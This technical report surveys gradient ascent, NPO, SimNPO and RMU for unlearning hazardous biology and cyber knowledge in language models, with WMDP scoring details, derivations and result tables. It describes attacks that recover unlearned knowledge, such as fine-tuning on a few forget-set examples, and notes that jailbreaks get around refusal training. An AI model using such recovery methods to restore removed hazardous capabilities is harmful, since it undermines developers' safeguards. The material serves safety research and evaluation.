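# Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimization for Removing Biosecurity and Cybersecurity Knowledge from Language Models

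## What the hazardous-knowledge benchmarks measure

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it loses a specific part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first studied unlearning for privacy, because a company asked to delete a person's data has to deal with the models it trained on that data as well as its databases. More recently, they have applied it to large language models to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological attack or break into computer systems.

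Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) train a model to give low probability to texts about a dangerous subject. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method they are usually compared with, scrambles the model's internal activations on such texts. To check whether these methods work, researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. The most widely used is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).

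### Why remove knowledge at all

Developers usually safeguard a language model with refusal training, which means fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, though, and people keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning makes a model inherently safer, because someone who jailbreaks an unlearned model still can't get useful hazardous knowledge from it.

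That argument holds only if the knowledge is gone. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ask whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it, as refusal training does. They consider unlearning to have failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them using data that has little or nothing to do with the dangerous subject. Much of the evidence on gradient ascent and NPO bears on whether the knowledge is removed or hidden.

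A developer could also keep the dangerous texts out of the training data. For an existing model this means retraining, which usually costs too much, and someone who builds on another company's model has no say over its training data. Removal by any method also has a drawback, because much of the knowledge is dual-use, especially in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues concede that removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the general public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

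Nearly every unlearning method works from two collections of text. The forget set holds texts, or question-answer pairs, whose knowledge the model should lose. The retain set holds texts that keep its other abilities in place while this happens. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the general problem as a single sum that training tries to make small:

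forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain set counts. When λ is zero, the sum has no term for preserving the model's other capabilities. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU differ mainly in the forget loss they use.

### The questions

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, led the consortium of academics and technical consultants that developed WMDP. The partners included the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists in each field first described how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions based on those descriptions. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

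The biology threat model runs from the idea for an attack, through a loop of designing, building and testing an agent, to its release. The writers concentrated on agents that spread from person to person, because they expect advances in synthetic biology to increase the risk from these agents most. For cybersecurity, they followed the stages of an intrusion: reconnaissance, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control. About 1,240 of the 1,987 cyber questions cover the second stage, which the writers emphasized and which is often the hardest for a human attacker. Only 20 cover reconnaissance. Many of the cyber questions require the model to interpret code or a network packet, so they test reading as well as recall.

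A public test of dangerous knowledge could serve as a study guide, so the writers screened the questions. They immediately dropped any that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question because those subjects raised most of the concern. Lawyers then helped assess the whole set for compliance with US export controls.

The remaining questions are called a "proxy" because they test knowledge one step removed from the real hazard. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, directly dangerous instructions that nobody should publish, and a level between them. The questions come from this middle level, and each tests a precursor to dangerous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it. The team hopes that a model that loses the middle level will also lose the more dangerous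 knowledge, and reports some support for this from a private set of more sensitive biology questions.

A model that scores poorly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps that works. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the biology part as a test of factual knowledge related to the risk, not as a measure of what a model could help someone do.

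The size of the benchmark causes some confusion, because sources give two totals. Both are right, for different versions.

| Part | First version | Since April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology (WMDP-Bio) | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

The project's readme, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, dates the change to 23 April 2024. The maintainers fixed formatting errors and removed cyber questions that were too long to run conveniently and biology questions with too little potential for misuse, after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The counts are consistent with this explanation. Nearly half of the net loss in biology came from questions on viral vectors, which have wide medical uses, and most of the loss in cyber came from questions that ask the model to review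 code. The conference version of the paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), gives 3,668 questions, which is the number to use. But some early experiments used the older set, including Li and colleagues' test of whether fine-tuning brings cyber knowledge back.

The rest of this report makes little use of the chemistry questions. Li and colleagues published them only for measurement because they doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities.

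### The texts used for training

The benchmark comes with its own forget sets. The biology set consists of research papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, that the benchmark's writers used to generate the questions. O'Brien and colleagues counted 24,453 documents in it. Researchers must request access through a form from CAIS & SecureBio and agree not to share the papers beyond their collaborators.

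For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for passages that matched a list of keywords about offensive techniques. They then used the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. The resulting set has about 1,000 documents, according to CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* download page, and is far smaller than the biology set. Comparing results across the two fields therefore also means comparing a large forget set of scientific papers with a small one of scraped code and notes.

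Li and colleagues also built retain sets to match the forget sets, using general biology papers that avoid the dangerous topics and GitHub passages on ordinary subjects such as databases and operating systems. They chose to train with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead, because RMU did better in their trials when the retain set looked nothing like the forget set. When the two sets were closely related, training on the retain set tended to restore the knowledge that training on the forget set was removing. They released the specialised retain sets for others to try.

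*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), which compares twelve methods on the biology questions, still draws its retain set from Wikitext. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge a drawback of using Wikitext. Encyclopedia articles on every subject provide almost no information about where dangerous virology ends and textbook virology begins, so any method that relies on them has to be imprecise near that border.

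Not all methods use the forget set in the same form. The papers are plain text, but Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from them and trained NPO to make the correct answers less likely. For the retain set, they mixed question-answer pairs on harmless topics with ordinary assistant conversations. Two studies that both report "NPO on WMDP" may therefore have trained on rather different material.

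### How this differs from deleting a book

Much unlearning research has a narrower target, such as one novel or one person's records. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes removing specific, identifiable data as the most workable use of unlearning, and removing a capability as much harder. Someone can identify every record about a person, but a model learns virology from an unknown number of documents scattered through its pretraining data, so nobody can list them all. A model may also rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless facts that it kept.

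The standard benchmarks for the narrower task avoid part of this difficulty because experimenters know exactly which texts they added. In TOFU, which uses invented facts, and MUSE, which uses news and books, they first fine-tune a model to memorise the target texts, then try to remove them. WMDP has no such step, so the knowledge to be removed is whatever the model picked up in pretraining, which is closer to the problem a developer faces. Omitting the step also avoids some damage to the model, since Fan and colleagues found that the preparatory fine-tuning in TOFU and MUSE substantially reduces a model's ability to follow instructions before unlearning starts.

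Ideally, unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the target texts. If the model learned those texts in a short round of fine-tuning, experimenters can make this reference model by repeating the fine-tuning without them. Most WMDP studies use models for which no such reference exists.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch come closest to showing how a model behaves when it never learned the material. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, using the original data for some models and, for others, data filtered to remove documents that might contain the biology knowledge. Their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The comparison is rough because these models aren't filtered versions of the ones in the unlearning studies, and the filter erred on the side of removing too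 much.

WMDP studies must also keep the test questions out of training, which privacy work usually doesn't have to do. Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalise from a sample of texts to a whole field of knowledge, and a model that had only learned to fail 1,273 particular questions would be no safer. The separation is incomplete in biology because the forget set contains the papers the questions were based on. A good biology score therefore shows that forgetting carries over from a paper to questions about it, but is weaker evidence that the model has forgotten material from papers outside the forget set.

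### How the scoring works

The usual WMDP test gives the model a question with four lettered options and no worked examples. The evaluator then compares the model's logits, the numerical scores it gives to each possible next token, for the letters A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest logit counts as the answer, even when the model would actually have written a refusal or nonsense. Łucki and colleagues choose this method because it can detect knowledge that a refusal would hide, but it provides little evidence about what the model writes when it isn't given four options.

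Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, and nearly everyone compares results with this chance level. A guesser's score would fall between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts at the 1,273 biosecurity questions, and between about 23.1% and 26.9% in 95% of attempts at the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

A model with no knowledge of biology can still score above the 25% expected by chance, because the questions leak clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they removed the questions that three language models could guess from the answer options alone, 868 of the 1,273 remained. These clues also make low scores harder to interpret. If the original model used them, an unlearned model that scores 28% has stopped doing so, which means that unlearning changed how it handles the test as well as what it knows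 about viruses. A lower multiple-choice score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less. Models trained on filtered data fell to chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, but on multiple choice they did somewhat better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts internal activations.

Studies usually measure the damage to a model's other knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Guessing scores 25% on this test too, so losses are larger than they first appear. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters that many of these studies use, scores 58.1%, about 33 points above guessing. A six-point drop removes nearly a fifth of that margin.

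Some papers report unlearning effectiveness (UE) instead of accuracy. In the 2025 paper on relearning attacks, Fan and colleagues define UE as one minus accuracy on the WMDP questions, so a higher number means more forgetting and a model at chance has a UE of 0.75. In the twelve-method comparison, however, Fan and colleagues use the same name for plain accuracy, so lower numbers are better. Their multiple-choice "UE" of 0.28 for NPO is 0.72 under the first definition, which this report uses from here on.

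The remaining measure, the recovered share, is the accuracy an attack regains divided by the accuracy unlearning removed. In experiments by Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 29.5% after NPO. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples from the forget set raised its score to 47.4%. Unlearning had removed 34.9 points and fine-tuning regained 17.9, so the recovered share is 17.9 / 34.9, or 51%.

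The share makes it possible to compare models that started from different heights, but it becomes unreliable when unlearning removed little in the first place. Li and colleagues put Zephyr-7B at 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cyber ones. Going all the way down to chance would remove 38.7 points in biology and only 19 in cyber, so an error of one point in the score after an attack moves the share by under 3 percentage points in the first case and by more than 5 in the second. (The same model scores 63.7% in one study and 64.4% in the other, which is a reason to take all three numbers in a share from a single study.)

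### What the attacker can reach

An attack that is hopeless against one deployment may be trivial against another, and the studies assume two kinds of access.

When a company offers a model through an interface, it keeps the model on its own servers. An attacker can send prompts and read the replies, and perhaps the logits, but can't see the model's internals. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, subject to the company's checks. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this setting.

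An attacker with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on anything, delete parts of it, or alter its activations while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, and the developer can't recall the copies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU doesn't withstand such attackers, because fine-tuning on the cyber forget set restored the model's performance. Łucki and colleagues assume access to the weights throughout, and some of their attacks also use the original model from before unlearning. They know that this is more than RMU's designers meant to defend against, but they use these attacks because they reveal whether the knowledge is still in the weights, which matters even for a company that never releases its weights.

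It remains unclear whether any developer has used gradient ascent or NPO on a model it deployed. Public examples of models unlearned on WMDP include checkpoints released for research. CAIS offers RMU versions of Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B, and the academic group OPTML-Group has posted *SimNPO-WMDP-llama3-8b*, a Llama 3 model treated with a simplified form of NPO. Several large developers have publicly mentioned a different measure, filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, as of August 2025 none of them had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

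## The training objectives and what their mathematics predicts

Every method here minimises the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss. The formulas for these two losses give some reason to expect particular failures before any experiment.

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text y after a prompt x. For a passage from a scientific paper, there is no prompt and y is the whole passage. A language model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the ones before it, so log π_θ(y|x) is a sum over tokens. The prediction loss is −log π_θ(y|x), which is zero when the model gives the text probability 1 and grows as the text becomes less probable. Logarithms are natural, so losses are in nats, and each loss below is an average over the forget set or the retain set.

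### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss. Gradient ascent (GA) raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising its negative:

GA forget loss = log π_θ(y|x)

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set. With f marking a forget-set text and r a retain-set text:

GradDiff loss = log π_θ(y_f|x_f) − λ log π_θ(y_r|x_r)

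The usual argument for GA, given by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is that the model learned the forget set by descending this loss, so climbing it should roughly undo the learning. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reject this argument in their survey of unlearning methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, because GA starts a new path through the space of weights and doesn't retrace the old one. That seems right for knowledge from pretraining. GA follows the gradient at the finished model's weights, and that gradient may have little in common with the gradients from when the model first trained on the text.

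### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the GA loss can keep falling however improbable the forget set becomes. For a single token with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. Ordinary training settles down because this gradient vanishes as p approaches 1. GA lowers p, so the gradient grows during training, from 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 to 0.999 when it is 0.001.

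*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "inverse confidence" effect, since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The paper estimates side effects by taking the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the prediction loss on other data. For GA on TOFU, the benchmark of invented facts, the estimated damage to data the model should keep was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and it peaked at the same time. Most of this damage was in the shallow layers. But when the researchers kept the amount of unlearning small, GA affected the forget set more than it affected other data, so the problem comes from continuing to unlearn for too long.

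What does an endless push do to the weights? Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, answer this for a feedforward network. They first prove that if GA drives the prediction loss to infinity, the logits must grow without bound as well. (The loss on a token can exceed the gap between its logit and the largest logit by at most the log of the vocabulary size, so an infinite loss needs an infinite gap.) They then show what follows in the last layer:

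- If the activations entering the layer stay bounded, its weights grow without bound.
- If the activations have no bound, the gradient on the weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps.

Many language models normalise the activations before the last layer, which puts them in the bounded case as long as the normalisation's learned scale doesn't also grow. The theorem concerns a limit that no real run reaches, and the proof leaves out attention layers, though Garg and colleagues found in experiments that attention weights grew much less than feedforward ones. They also saw excessive growth under GradDiff, which the proof doesn't cover.

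That last observation is expected, because the retain loss protects what the retain set covers but doesn't put a lower bound on the forget term. The retain loss itself can't fall below zero. If a model can tell the two kinds of text apart, it can keep lowering the probability of the forget set indefinitely while its predictions on the retain set stay the same.

Experiments on TOFU are consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues used GA to remove 1% of the invented authors, the model was closest at the sixth gradient step to one never trained on them, and then deteriorated sharply. When more authors were removed, GA models ended up repeating a single word fragment. In *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), removing 5% of the invented authors with GA reduced the benchmark's score for general ability from 0.62 to 0.00, whereas GradDiff kept it at 0.56. GradDiff did no better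 than GA at forgetting, since a statistical test easily distinguished each model from one trained without those authors (both p-values were below 10⁻⁸).

### How NPO slows down

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rejected half and put forget-set texts in it. Let π_ref be the probability under the original model, which stays frozen, and let r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the ratio of current to original probability. Then

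NPO forget loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β > 0 controls how sharply the loss levels off. Papers often write the same thing as −(2/β) log σ(−β log r), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the sigmoid function.

The gradient shows how this differs from GA. Differentiating the logarithm gives (2/β) × βr^β/(1 + r^β) × ∇log r. The original model is fixed, so ∇log r is the same as ∇log π_θ(y|x), the GA gradient. What remains is

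NPO gradient = w × GA gradient, with w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

GA is the case w = 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so r = 1 and w = 1, and NPO's first step is exactly a GA step. As the passage becomes less probable than it was originally, r falls towards zero and w falls with it. A very small β keeps w near 1 for longer, and NPO becomes GA as β approaches zero.

Papers call the NPO loss bounded because it can't go below zero. But the loss only approaches zero as r approaches zero, so NPO on its own has no finite point at which it stops. It keeps moving the model in the same direction as GA, more and more slowly.

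Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with two classes, the distance the model's outputs on the forget set move grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA but with the logarithm of that number under NPO, which they describe as exponentially slower. Taking ten times as many steps moves the outputs roughly ten times as far under GA, while late in an NPO run it adds only a roughly fixed distance. To see roughly why, suppose a passage has lost d nats of log-probability, so that r = e^−d. Once d is large, w is about 2e^(−βd), so each further nat takes longer to lose than the last, and d ends up growing like (log t)/β after t steps.

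The proof assumes conditions that unlearning on WMDP is unlikely to meet. The number of forget examples can't exceed the number of input dimensions, and the examples must be nearly orthogonal, but thousands of papers on related viruses overlap heavily. The theorem also omits the retain loss. It supports the ordering of the two methods, but it can't be used to calculate when a seven-billion-parameter model will break.

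Like GA, NPO uses a loss that doesn't specify what the model should predict instead of the forget-set text. Because probabilities must sum to one, any probability that text loses goes to other outputs. Shankar and colleagues warn of a "squeezing effect", in which much of it goes to paraphrases with the same meaning. There is some evidence that the shift has a consistent direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, checked NPO models at intervals during training on TOFU and found that the updates pointed throughout towards the answers the finished model gave. A model trained to forget a biosecurity paper could therefore lose its wording but keep its content.

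### What the weight does to a long passage

The ratio r compares the probabilities of whole passages, so small changes per token add up over long texts such as scientific papers. If unlearning lowers the log-probability of each token in a 512-token passage by an average of 0.2 nats, a typical token becomes about 18% less probable, but the log-probability of the whole passage falls by 512 × 0.2 ≈ 102 nats.

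At β = 0.1, r^β is e^−10.24 and w is about 0.00007, so NPO's gradient on the passage is almost zero. At β = 0.01, r^β is e^−1.024 and w is about 0.53, so the gradient is still about half as large as GA's. The table gives w for shorter texts with the same drop in log-probability per token.

| Length of text | w at β = 0.1 | w at β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 100 tokens | 0.24 | 0.90 |
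| 512 tokens | 0.00007 | 0.53 |

These numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment. They assume that the training code sums log-probabilities over the passage, as the formula does, rather than averaging them.

For a given fall in log-probability per token, w depends only on β multiplied by length, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts were. A setting that works on one-sentence answers can be far too large for pages of virology. With 512 tokens and β = 0.1, w drops to one half after a total fall of 11 nats, when each token is only about 2% less probable on average. Most of the forgetting would then have to happen in the first few steps, while w is still close to 1 and NPO still behaves like GA. Łucki and colleagues trained NPO on question-answer pairs instead of papers, which avoided much of this problem.

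Training can continue even when w is tiny. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, and they point out that multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore makes no practical difference. A small w matters when a retain loss acts on the same parameters, because the retain gradient keeps its full size while the forget gradient shrinks to almost nothing. If the retain loss then pushes the passage's probability back up, r and w rise again. The run is likely to settle where the two gradients balance, which on long texts could be soon after it starts.

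Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. When they increased the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2, NPO's forgetting on TOFU improved, perhaps because the model kept the form of an answer and lost only the facts. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse, which they attributed to the smaller relative size of the NPO term.

### SimNPO

NPO measures everything against the original model, and in *Simplicity Prevails* Fan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. A text that the model barely knew and one that it knew almost by heart must fall by the same factor before NPO eases off, although the barely known text needed little unlearning to begin with. Nor does the weight tell texts apart early on, when it is close to 1 for all of them. They therefore drop the original model and divide by length:

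SimNPO forget loss = (2/β) log(1 + e^γ g^β)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and g = π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean of their probabilities. The margin γ ≥ 0 is normally zero, in which case the gradient is again GA's multiplied by a weight, now 2g^β/(|y|(1 + g^β)).

Suppose the loss on the same 512-token passage rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats per token. At β = 0.1, SimNPO's weight before the division by length falls from 0.900 to 0.890, while NPO's falls from 1 to 0.00007. SimNPO therefore shouldn't stall on long texts, but at this setting it has the opposite weakness. Its weight falls so little that its updates stay close to GA's, with less weight on long texts. A larger β slows the updates more as the loss rises, and at β = 1 the weight falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

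Experiments so far don't settle the effect of length. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues found that NPO forgot the longer half of the answers better than the shorter half, with scores of 0.81 and 0.58 respectively, where 1 is perfect. This looks like the reverse of what the table implies. They attribute it to the original model handling long answers less well, which makes those answers easier to forget. TOFU's answers are also only about a sentence long, and NPO's weight stays well above zero at that length.

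Another remedy is to compute NPO's weight separately for each token. If a token's log-probability falls by 0.2 nats, its weight is then w = 0.99 at β = 0.1, regardless of the passage's length. Wang and colleagues found that this usually removed more of the TOFU forget set than ordinary NPO while doing less damage. Other variants keep NPO's weight unchanged and add sharpness-aware or invariance terms to make the forgetting harder to reverse.

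### RMU and its predecessor

In their comparison of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues put GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO in one family, "divergence-driven" methods, because all of them drive the model's predictions away from the original's. RMU belongs to a family that works on internal representations. Let h_θ(t) be the activations of one chosen middle layer at token t, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, and let h_ref(t) be the same activations in the original model. Then

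RMU forget loss = ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

RMU retain loss = ‖h_θ(t) − h_ref(t)‖²

where ‖·‖² is squared length, u is a random direction and c > 0 is a scale. The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that u comes from a single random draw before training and stays the same throughout.

RMU's forget loss is minimized when h_θ(t) = c·u. Its gradient with respect to the activations is 2(h_θ(t) − c·u), which shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance and is zero at the minimum, so the loss doesn't push the activations past that point. If training succeeds, every token of hazardous text produces the same activations at that layer, and the layers above can't distinguish one such text from another. Dang, Pham and colleagues show theoretically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in its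 next token. RMU therefore also makes hazardous text less probable, but only as a side effect.

Two further features limit the damage. Li and colleagues found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which is three of the 32 layers in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The retain loss is also stricter than GradDiff's because it penalizes changes to all 4,096 numbers for every retain-set token, while GradDiff constrains only the probability of the next token.

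RMU's forget loss has a finite target, but training toward it can still damage the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues tested RMU on TOFU and found that it was very sensitive to the choice of layer and of c. A middle layer worked better than a shallow or deep one, and some values of c had the opposite effect to unlearning. By their dot-product estimate, the forget loss alone harmed performance on other data about as much as on the forget set. RMU's ability to preserve other knowledge must therefore depend a good deal on its retain loss and on careful tuning.

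Readers who go back to the first version of the WMDP paper will find a different method there, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). It has the same retain loss and updates the same few layers, but the target isn't random. For each keyword, such as "penetration testing", Li and colleagues ran the original model on a prompt describing it as a novice in the subject and on another describing it as an expert, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They called the result a control vector, v. The forget loss was

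CUT forget loss = ‖h_θ(t) − (h_ref(t) + c·v)‖²

with v picked at random from the set of control vectors for each batch. The idea was to move the model towards a novice's level of knowledge. CUT shifts each activation by a fixed amount and so, in principle, leaves the differences between hazardous texts intact. RMU replaces the activations altogether. The published version of the paper presents RMU, and results for CUT shouldn't be read as results for RMU.

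### The same losses seen from inside the model

RMU acts on activations directly, while GA and NPO act on them through the output. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to put the three methods in one framework. By the chain rule, each loss changes the weights that produce an activation h through g, the gradient of the loss with respect to h. For RMU, g is proportional to h − c·u, the difference between the activation and its target. For GA, g is the difference between the one-hot vector for the correct token and the model's predicted probabilities, backpropagated through the later layers. For NPO, g is GA's gradient multiplied by w.

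They then split the activations on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Write σ_k² for the variance along direction k. A few directions account for most of the total. The analysis reaches two conclusions:

- Unlearning moves the activations mostly along these few directions, by a squared distance proportional to σ_k².
- If an attacker fine-tunes the model on similar text for T steps, the fraction of the change that this reverses along direction k is about 1 − exp(−aσ_k²T), where a is a positive constant.

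Because of the exponential, when fine-tuning has reversed 3% of the change along one direction, it has reversed about 95% along a direction with 100 times the variance. GA, NPO and RMU would then all have most of their effect along the directions where an attacker can undo it fastest. Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B with cybersecurity texts show this pattern for all three methods, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the leading directions.

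The measurements are more convincing than the derivation, which rests on strong assumptions. The derivation treats training as linear, so that small changes in the weights produce proportional changes in the activations. It also assumes that an update made on one text shifts the activations on every other text equally. Taken literally, this second assumption would rule out selective unlearning, because activations on harmless text would shift as much as those on hazardous text. Xiao and colleagues describe the linear approximation as useful while the number and size of the steps are modest, so it can't describe a GA run that is already collapsing.

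For GA and NPO, the derivation also assumes that the model already predicts the forget set almost perfectly, which is reasonable for facts the model has just memorised but doubtful for a journal article from pretraining. It further assumes that the later layers roughly preserve the ranking of directions. For RMU, it treats the random target as small noise, although RMU normally uses a large target.

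### What experiments should find

Gradient ascent should make the model collapse, with accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions and on MMLU both falling towards the chance level of 25%. The scores would depend heavily on when training stopped. Adding a retain loss should protect MMLU accuracy for longer, but the choice of stopping point would be just as arbitrary.

With long passages, β around 0.1 and a retain loss, NPO should slow down early and leave accuracy on hazardous questions well above chance. A smaller β, shorter texts or SimNPO should allow more unlearning, at greater risk to other abilities. Even a large fall in the probability of the papers may not lower the WMDP score much, because the score depends on which of four answer letters has the highest logit, and neither GA's loss nor NPO's measures that when the forget set is plain text.

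RMU should bring accuracy on hazardous questions close to chance because it disrupts activations that every later layer depends on. MMLU accuracy should stay mostly intact, since the disruption is limited to text that the three trained layers classify as hazardous. Any unintended loss should be in harmless subjects, such as ordinary virology, whose activations at that depth are similar to those of hazardous text.

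The formulas give no reason to expect that GA, NPO or RMU erases knowledge. GA and NPO penalise the model's outputs, and RMU penalises the activations of one middle layer. If the analysis by Xiao and colleagues is roughly right, fine-tuning on related text should restore much of the accuracy lost under all three methods.

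## Biosecurity questions: knowledge removed and general ability lost

### The 2024 baselines

Gradient ascent did badly in its first test on WMDP. When Li and colleagues released the first version of the benchmark in 2024, they ran three existing unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and compared them with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. One of the three was LLMU, which Yuanshun Yao and colleagues had proposed the year before as a way to make a model forget harmful answers. Its loss is a weighted sum:

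LLMU loss = forget weight × log π_θ(y_f|x_f) + random weight × random loss + normal weight × normal loss

The first term is the GA forget loss. The random loss trains the model to respond to forget-set prompts with unrelated text, and the normal loss penalises changes in its predictions on ordinary text. Li and colleagues fixed the weights of the random and normal losses at 1 and tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the forget loss.

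The original model scored 65.5% on WMDP-Bio and 58.5% on MMLU. After unlearning with LLMU, it scored 59.5% and 45.2%. Its margin above the 25% expected from guessing fell by 15% on WMDP-Bio and by 40% on MMLU. It also got 1.00, the lowest possible score, on a test of conversation, though it still answered most of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly.

Some of this may come from how Li and colleagues ran the method. LLMU normally stops once the forget loss reaches a set maximum, a safeguard needed because gradient ascent has no stopping point of its own. They instead trained for a fixed 500, 750 or 1,000 steps. They also cut every sample to 200 characters and used batches of two, so the longest run saw at most 2,000 snippets covering both biology and cybersecurity, about as much text as ten research papers. LLMU's result shows that training for many steps on little text damages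 general ability. It is weaker evidence about what gradient ascent would do with whole passages and a sensible stopping rule.

The other two baselines were SCRUB and SSD. SCRUB is similar to GradDiff. It alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and pulling them back towards the original's on the retain set. It scored 45.2% on WMDP-Bio and 53.7% on MMLU, though an appendix to the same paper gives 43.4% and 51.9%. Li and colleagues point to earlier work in which SCRUB did poorly when the forget set held only a small part of the relevant training data, as it does here. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, scored 55.2% on WMDP-Bio and 41.5% on MMLU.

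CUT reached 29.3% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and 57.0% on MMLU. Li and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for LLMU and 36 for SSD, but these baselines either left WMDP accuracy high or greatly reduced MMLU accuracy. The comparison did not include NPO because Zhang and colleagues published it a month later.

### The scores side by side

The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning, with no attack on the model. *Simplicity Prevails* reports one minus accuracy, so its 0.74 for NPO appears here as 26%. "Papers" means the method trained on plain text from the biology forget set, and "questions" means it trained on question-answer pairs written from that set.

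| Study | Model | Method | Forget set | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | LLMU | Papers, 200-character snippets | 65.5 → 59.5 | 58.5 → 45.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | Papers | 65.5 → 45.2 | 58.5 → 53.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SSD | Papers | 65.5 → 55.2 | 58.5 → 41.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | CUT | Papers | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
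| Li and colleagues | Yi-34B | CUT | Papers | 76.3 → 30.9 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | NPO | Questions | 64.4 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 52.1 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | DPO (refusals) | Questions | 64.4 → 27.9 | 58.1 → 49.7 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RMU, released model | Papers | 64.4 → 29.9 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Fan and colleagues, *Simplicity Prevails* | Zephyr-7B | NPO | Papers | 65 → 26 | 59 → 44 |
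| Fan and colleagues, *Simplicity Prevails* | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | Papers | 65 → 26 | 59 → 48 |
| Fan and colleagues, *Simplicity Prevails* | Zephyr-7B | RMU | Papers | 65 → 32 | 59 → 57 |
| Fan and colleagues, twelve methods | Llama-3-8B | NPO | Papers | After: 28 | After: 46 |
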